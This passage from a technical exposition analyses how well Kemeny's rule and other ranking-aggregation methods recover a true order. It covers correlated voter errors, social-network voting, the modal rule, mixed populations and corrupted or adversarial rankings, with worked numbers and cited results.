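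Most of the precise results here assume that comparisons of all pairs are equally accurate. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025) note in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* that this assumption often fits real data poorly. Their review covers models in which accuracy varies between pairs, as well as the related problem of ranking experts by their answers to a set of questions, assuming that a better expert is at least as likely to be right on every question. A recent fast algorithm reaches the best possible accuracy for ranking experts, which researchers had widely conjectured no fast algorithm could do. Error in this result depends on how much the experts' abilities differ, so confusing two nearly equal experts adds little error.

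## Shared errors, mixed populations and corrupted rankings

The recovery theorem assumes that voters err independently, report on the same true order and report honestly. Real judges may talk to each other, disagree about what counts as better, or cheat. The Kemeny ranking then usually still converges, because the fraction N_ij/m still approaches a limit for each pair, but that limit can be on the wrong side of 1/2.

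### A cue that misleads everyone

Suppose item a is truly better than item b. With probability 0.2, b has some misleading feature, such as great length, and each voter then orders the pair correctly with probability 0.4. Otherwise, each voter orders it correctly with probability 0.7. Given whether b has the misleading feature, the voters err independently.

On average a voter is right with probability 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.64. If the voters were independent, the probability of a correct majority would tend to 1 as their number grows. But the cue affects all of them at once, so a large majority is almost certainly wrong when the cue is present and almost certainly right when it is absent. The probability of a correct majority therefore tends to 0.8.

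| Voters | Correct majority, independent voters at 64% | Correct majority, shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 11 | 83.4% | 78.7% |
| 31 | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| 101 | 99.8% | 80.4% |
| 1,001 | 100.0% | 80.0% |

With the cue, a panel of 31 voters works best. A larger panel makes fewer chance errors, but it is also less likely to reach a correct majority by chance when the cue is present.

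Two voters' answers have a correlation of only about 0.06 here, but that is enough to make the proof of the jury theorem fail. For independent voters, the variance of the share of correct answers is 0.2304/m, which tends to 0 as m grows. With the cue, this variance tends to 0.0144, the variance of the accuracy itself.

Correlation doesn't always prevent recovery. If the cue lowered accuracy to 0.55 and voters were otherwise right with probability 0.6625, the average would still be 0.64 and the answers would still be correlated. But the probability that the majority is right would approach 1 as the number of voters grows, with or without the cue.

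In general, if voters are independent given the circumstances they share, Kemeny's rule converges to the order that best fits the pairwise probabilities in those circumstances. The chance of recovery therefore tends to the probability that the circumstances favour the true order, which can be small for long lists. Suppose ten items have a separate, independent cue of this kind for each pair of neighbours. Kemeny's rule can recover the true order only if all nine neighbouring majorities are right, and in the limit this has probability 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent. Errors that a language model repeats for every shuffle of a list have the same effect.

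The votes may still contain information that the majority rule does not use. In a large sample from the example, a is better if 70 or 40 per cent of the votes rank it above b, and b is better if 30 or 60 per cent do. Someone who knew these accuracies would therefore go against a 60 per cent majority. In practice we rarely know how strongly a cue misleads people, or even that the cue exists.

### Voting on a social network

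Errors can also spread through conversations, where each one influences only a few voters. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, model this with a network in which each link joins two voters who talk to each other:

1. Each item has a true quality, and the true ranking orders the items by quality.
2. Each conversation produces a noisy estimate of every item's quality, drawn from a normal distribution around the true value. All these estimates are independent.
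3. Each voter takes a weighted average of the estimates from their own conversations and ranks the items by the result.

Two voters who talk to each other share an estimate, so their votes are correlated. The voting rule uses only the rankings, not the network, the estimates or the weights.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that all majority-following rules, including Kemeny's, recover the true ranking with a probability that tends to 1 as the network grows, whatever its shape. They assume that the items' qualities differ by at least a minimum gap, that the variance of the estimates is limited, and that voters with many conversations don't rely too heavily on a few of them. Simple averaging satisfies the last condition.

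The proof divides the m voters into those with at most m^(3/4) conversations and those with more. Each voter in the first group is correlated with relatively few others, so the variance of the group's share of correct votes is at most of order m^(3/4) divided by the group's size. If the group is a fixed fraction of the network, the variance tends to 0, and Chebyshev's inequality works as it does for independent voters. Voters in the second group average so many estimates that each one's chance of misordering a given pair is at most of order 1/m^(3/2). Even summed over all m voters, this chance tends to 0. If the first group is too small for Chebyshev's inequality, the second group outvotes it.

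Borda's rule and other methods whose points fall with every position also recover the truth if all the estimates have the same variance. They can fail if some items are harder to judge than others. In one of the paper's counterexamples, items a, b and c have qualities 9, 7 and 3, and their estimates have standard deviations 17, 2 and 1. If each voter has one separate conversation, the probabilities are

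```
p_ab = 0.546,   p_ac = 0.638,   p_bc = 0.963
```

All three pairwise majorities are right in the limit, so Kemeny's rule converges to a, b, c. But the expected Borda scores are 1.18 for a, 1.42 for b and 0.40 for c, so Borda's rule puts b first. The estimates of a vary so much that a often comes last.

Plurality can fail even with equal variances. Suppose all the voters but one talk to each other, and the remaining voter talks to only one of them. In a large network, almost all the well-connected voters report the order a, b, c. The remaining voter may put c first, and this single vote ranks c above b because nobody puts b first.

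These results depend on having many separate conversations. Procaccia and colleagues also consider a network in which one central voter talks to everyone else, and the others adopt the central voter's initial ranking in place of their own. Nearly all the votes are then identical, so the Kemeny ranking is correct only if the central voter's initial ranking was. If we knew the network, we could do better by using the central voter's final ranking, which draws on everyone's initial opinions.

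### When the most frequent ranking is right

Even independent, honest voters can have a wrong majority on some pair while reporting the true ranking more often than any other. Let the true order be a, b, c, and suppose voters report a, b, c with probability 0.4, b, a, c with probability 0.3 and b, c, a with probability 0.3. Then

```
p_ab = 0.4,   p_ac = 0.7,   p_bc = 1
```

so h is −0.1 and the Kemeny ranking converges to b, a, c. Its expected distance to a vote is 0.7, against 0.9 for the true order. The two wrong rankings are each less common than the true one, but they contain the same error, and together they outvote it.

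The modal ranking rule, which returns the most frequent ranking, recovers the truth here. By a normal approximation, it needs about 260 votes to do so with 95 per cent probability. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove in *Modal Ranking* that this rule converges for every noise model that is monotonic in some distance, meaning that rankings closer to the truth are more probable. Under such a model the true ranking is the most probable report, because it is at distance 0 from itself and every other ranking is further away. In a large sample it is therefore almost certainly the most frequent.

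They also prove that no other generalised scoring rule satisfying a continuity condition converges for all distances, apart from rules that differ only in how they break ties. A generalised scoring rule turns each vote into a list of numbers, adds up the lists, and chooses a ranking by comparing the totals. Kemeny's rule, Borda's, Copeland's, ranked pairs and the single transferable vote are all generalised scoring rules that satisfy the condition if every tied outcome has some chance of winning.

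The uniqueness proof starts with any set of votes that has a single most frequent ranking r. Caragiannis and colleagues construct a distance for which the frequencies of these votes form a monotonic noise model with r as the true ranking. A rule that converges for every distance must return r for large samples from that model, and the frequencies in those samples are close to the original ones. The continuity condition then implies that the rule also returns r for the original votes.

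A separate theorem shows that with three or more items, no majority-following or position-following rule converges for all distances. For majority-following rules, the proof uses an example like the one above, with probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

Despite the theorem, the modal rule is not better than Kemeny's in general, because the true ranking isn't always the most common report. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and voters report a, c, b with probability 0.36, b, a, c with probability 0.34 and a, b, c with probability 0.30. Then p_ab is 0.66, p_ac is 1 and p_bc is 0.64, so Kemeny's rule recovers the truth, while the modal rule converges to a, c, b. The modal rule can also fail in the social network model when the estimates have unequal variances.

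The larger problem is the number of votes the modal rule needs. Caragiannis and colleagues note that unless there are very many voters, each ranking is likely to appear at most once, and the most frequent ranking then provides no guidance. We can estimate the number needed for the Mallows model with ten items and p = 0.6, where a vote equals the true ranking with a probability of about 1 in 4,200. A sample of 1,000 votes has a 79 per cent chance of not containing the true ranking. By a normal approximation, the modal rule needs roughly 370,000 votes for a 95 per cent chance of success, whereas Kemeny's rule needs about 160. Each additional item nearly triples the number of votes the modal rule needs.

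### Groups with different orders

So far there has been one true order for all voters. Now suppose a share w of the voters report noisily on one order and the rest on another. On pairs that the two orders rank the same way, the majority settles on the shared answer. On a disputed pair, let h1 be the first group's margin in favour of its own order, and h2 the second group's. In the limit, the majority sides with the first group if

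```
w · h1 > (1 − w) · h2
```

If each group is equally accurate on all pairs, as Condorcet's voters are, the same group wins every disputed pair and the Kemeny ranking converges to that group's order. The winning group can be the smaller one. A group with 40 per cent of the voters and p = 0.9 outweighs the other 60 per cent if their p is 0.7, because 0.4 · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16 is more than 0.6 · (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.12.

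If the margins vary between pairs, each group can win some of them, and the limit can be nobody's order. Suppose the first group's order is a, b, c and the second's is c, a, b, with Mallows noise at p = 0.6 in both. The groups disagree about c's position. Each group is more accurate on pairs that are further apart in its own order:

- **Items a and c** are two places apart in the first group's order (margin 0.163) and neighbours in the second's (margin 0.1).
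- **Items b and c** are neighbours in the first group's order and two places apart in the second's.

When the groups are the same size, most voters therefore put a before c, as the first group does, and c before b, as the second does. Both groups put a before b, so the Kemeny ranking converges to a, c, b, which is halfway between the two orders. It converges to this ranking whenever the first group makes up between 38 and 62 per cent of the voters.

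An order that nobody reports may also be the true one. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, d, and three equally large groups of judges each make one systematic mistake. The first group always reports b, a, c, d, the second a, c, b, d, and the third a, b, d, c. At least two thirds of the judges are right on every pair, so Kemeny's rule recovers the true order. The modal rule would return one of the three mistaken orders.

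We can't tell from the votes alone which interpretation is correct. If the schools differ in their tastes rather than their errors, the same Kemeny ranking is a compromise, and there is no true order to recover.

### How many false rankings are harmless

Suppose now that there is one true order and the honest voters are independent, but a fraction e of the rankings is false. The most damaging false ranking is the exact reverse of the true order, which is wrong on every pair. If honest voters order a pair correctly with probability p, the share of all rankings that are right on it tends to (1 − e)·p. The majority is right in the limit if

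```
(1 − e) · p > 1/2,   that is,   e < 1 − 1/(2p)
```

The threshold is 37.5 per cent at p = 0.8 and 16.7 per cent at p = 0.6. If p is the honest voters' accuracy on the hardest pair, a fraction of false rankings below the threshold is harmless in the limit, whatever those rankings contain, because each can add at most one wrong vote on any pair.

With Condorcet's voters or Mallows noise, the threshold is also exact for reversed rankings. Honest voters are right about neighbours with probability exactly p, and Kemeny's rule can't recover the true order if the neighbouring majorities are wrong. Less extreme kinds of corruption have higher thresholds:

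| False rankings | Share of all rankings right on a pair | Harmless below | Threshold at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true order reversed | (1 − e)·p | 1 − 1/(2p) | 37.5% |
| An honest noisy ranking reversed | (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) | 1/2 | 50% |
| Random rankings | (1 − e)·p + e/2 | 1 | 100% |

Corrupted rankings that are harmless in the limit can still prevent recovery in a small sample. With ten items and p = 0.8, the recovery theorem requires 38 rankings for a 95 per cent chance of success if all are honest. If 30 per cent are copies of the true order reversed, the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.06 and the required number rises to 945. If 30 per cent are random instead, it rises only to 78.

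The calculation assumes the false rankings replace honest ones at random. An attacker who can choose which rankings to replace will pick those that order the target pair correctly. Each replacement then removes a correct vote, so the threshold falls to p − 1/2, or 30 per cent at p = 0.8.

Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) study this stronger kind of attack in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*. They define a breakdown function, the smallest change to the distribution of rankings that moves the Kemeny ranking by at least a given distance. To bound it, they move probability from the Kemeny ranking to its reverse. In one example with four items, a change of less than 5 per cent in the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs.

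How far a change in the votes can move the Kemeny ranking depends on the starting distribution. If nearly all voters report the same ranking, only a large change moves the Kemeny ranking far, but if the reports are almost random, a tiny change can reverse it. When the reports are divided almost evenly between two rankings that differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, a small change is enough to swap those two items but not to alter the ranking further. Goibert and colleagues give the example of fake reviews, which a seller can use to easily move a product above its close competitors. They propose merging items into tied groups when the votes barely separate them. This makes the ranking harder to manipulate, but it no longer recovers the order within a group.

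The modal rule is far easier to attack than Kemeny's. With ten items and Mallows noise at p = 0.6, the true ranking makes up only about 0.024 per cent of honest votes, so a slightly larger fraction of identical false rankings is enough to win. In a sample of 100,000, this is a few dozen votes, which would have almost no effect on the pairwise majorities.

### An experiment with 30 per cent corruption

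Le Caillec, Van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, tested several aggregation rules on corrupted data. The paper is mainly about networks in which computers aggregate rankings by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours, but this experiment kept all the rankings in one place. In each of 100 trials, they drew 100 rankings of 8 items from a Mallows model with phi = 0.5, so each ranking had a 2/3 chance of correctly ordering any given pair of items adjacent in the true order. They then replaced 30 per cent of the rankings, either with random ones or with rankings from a Mallows model centred on the reverse of the true order.

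The table gives the average number of pairs, out of 28, that each rule put in the wrong order. The footrule method here sorts items by their median position.

| Rule | Random rankings | Rankings centred on the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Footrule | 1.04 | 1.26 |

These errors fit the theory well. Random rankings lower the share of correct votes on neighbouring items from 66.7 to 61.7 per cent, and reversed rankings lower it to 56.7 per cent if they have the same noise as the honest ones. For 100 votes, a normal approximation then gives about 0.06 wrong pairs under Kemeny's rule with random rankings and 0.6 with reversed ones. Both shares are above 1/2, so the errors come from the small sample and would disappear with more rankings.

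A later version of the paper describes the adversarial rankings as exact copies of the reversed order. This can't be right, because their share, 30 per cent, exceeds the 25 per cent threshold for such copies at p = 2/3. On average, only 46.7 per cent of the votes on a neighbouring pair would then be correct, so Kemeny's rule would almost never recover the true order, and its average error would be about 1 or more.

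Copeland's method does nearly as well as Kemeny's because both return the Condorcet order when there is one. Le Caillec and colleagues also improved the Borda and Copeland rankings by swapping neighbours wherever the majority preferred the opposite order. The improved rankings had almost exactly the same total distance to the votes as the Kemeny ranking. Swapping is fast, so it can provide most of the Kemeny ranking's protection against corruption without the difficult computation.

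Le Caillec and colleagues also derive a guaranteed threshold for Copeland's method, h/√(2n(n − 1)) in our notation. For the honest voters in this experiment it is only 1.6 per cent, and it falls as the list gets longer. The guarantee is correct but much too cautious. The argument from pairwise majorities also applies to Copeland's method and gives a threshold of 25 per cent for any number of items, or 16.7 per cent if the attacker can choose which rankings to replace.

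### Guarantees from the average error alone

We can drop the noise model and assume only that the m rankings have, on average, at most t pairs in the wrong order. These errors may be shared, biased or malicious. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) prove in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes* that the Kemeny ranking then has at most 2t pairs in the wrong order.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The true ranking's average distance to the votes is at most t. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest average distance, so its average is at most t too. For each vote,

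```
distance(Kemeny, truth) ≤ distance(Kemeny, vote) + distance(vote, truth)
```

Averaging over all the votes shows that the Kemeny ranking has at most 2t wrong pairs. This bound holds for any number of votes. If t is below 1/2, the ranking has less than one wrong pair, so it matches the true order.

Exact recovery cannot be guaranteed even at t = 1/2. If half the voters report the true order and the other half swap its first two items, both orders have an average distance of 1/2 to the votes, so the true one cannot be identified from the votes. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that for an even number of votes and t up to (n/6)², no deterministic rule can guarantee a distance from the true order smaller than 2t, rounded down to a whole number. In this sense Kemeny's rule is as good as any other in the worst case. A rule that returns the ranking of a randomly chosen voter has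 an expected error of at most t, but any single result may be much worse.

The worst-case bound is very weak for data like those in the corruption experiment. The honest rankings average about 5.3 wrong pairs, and the noisy reversed ones about 22.7. The overall average is about 10.5, so the guarantee allows up to 21 wrong pairs out of 28, whereas Kemeny's rule averaged 0.58. Errors in the honest rankings partly cancel when they are independent, but the bound also has to cover the case where the rankings all make the same errors. Adding votes doesn't tighten the bound, because t is an average.

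If we know t, we can sometimes do better than the Kemeny ranking. Procaccia and colleagues list every ranking whose average distance to the votes is at most t, since any of these could be the truth, and choose the ranking that minimizes the largest distance to any of them. They tested this method on Mao and colleagues' rankings of puzzles and dots. When they gave it the true average error, it made fewer pairwise errors than Kemeny's rule and the other rules they tried. It still did better when t was moderately overestimated, but not reliably when t was underestimated. To use the method on new data, we would need a good estimate of t from earlier tasks with known answers.
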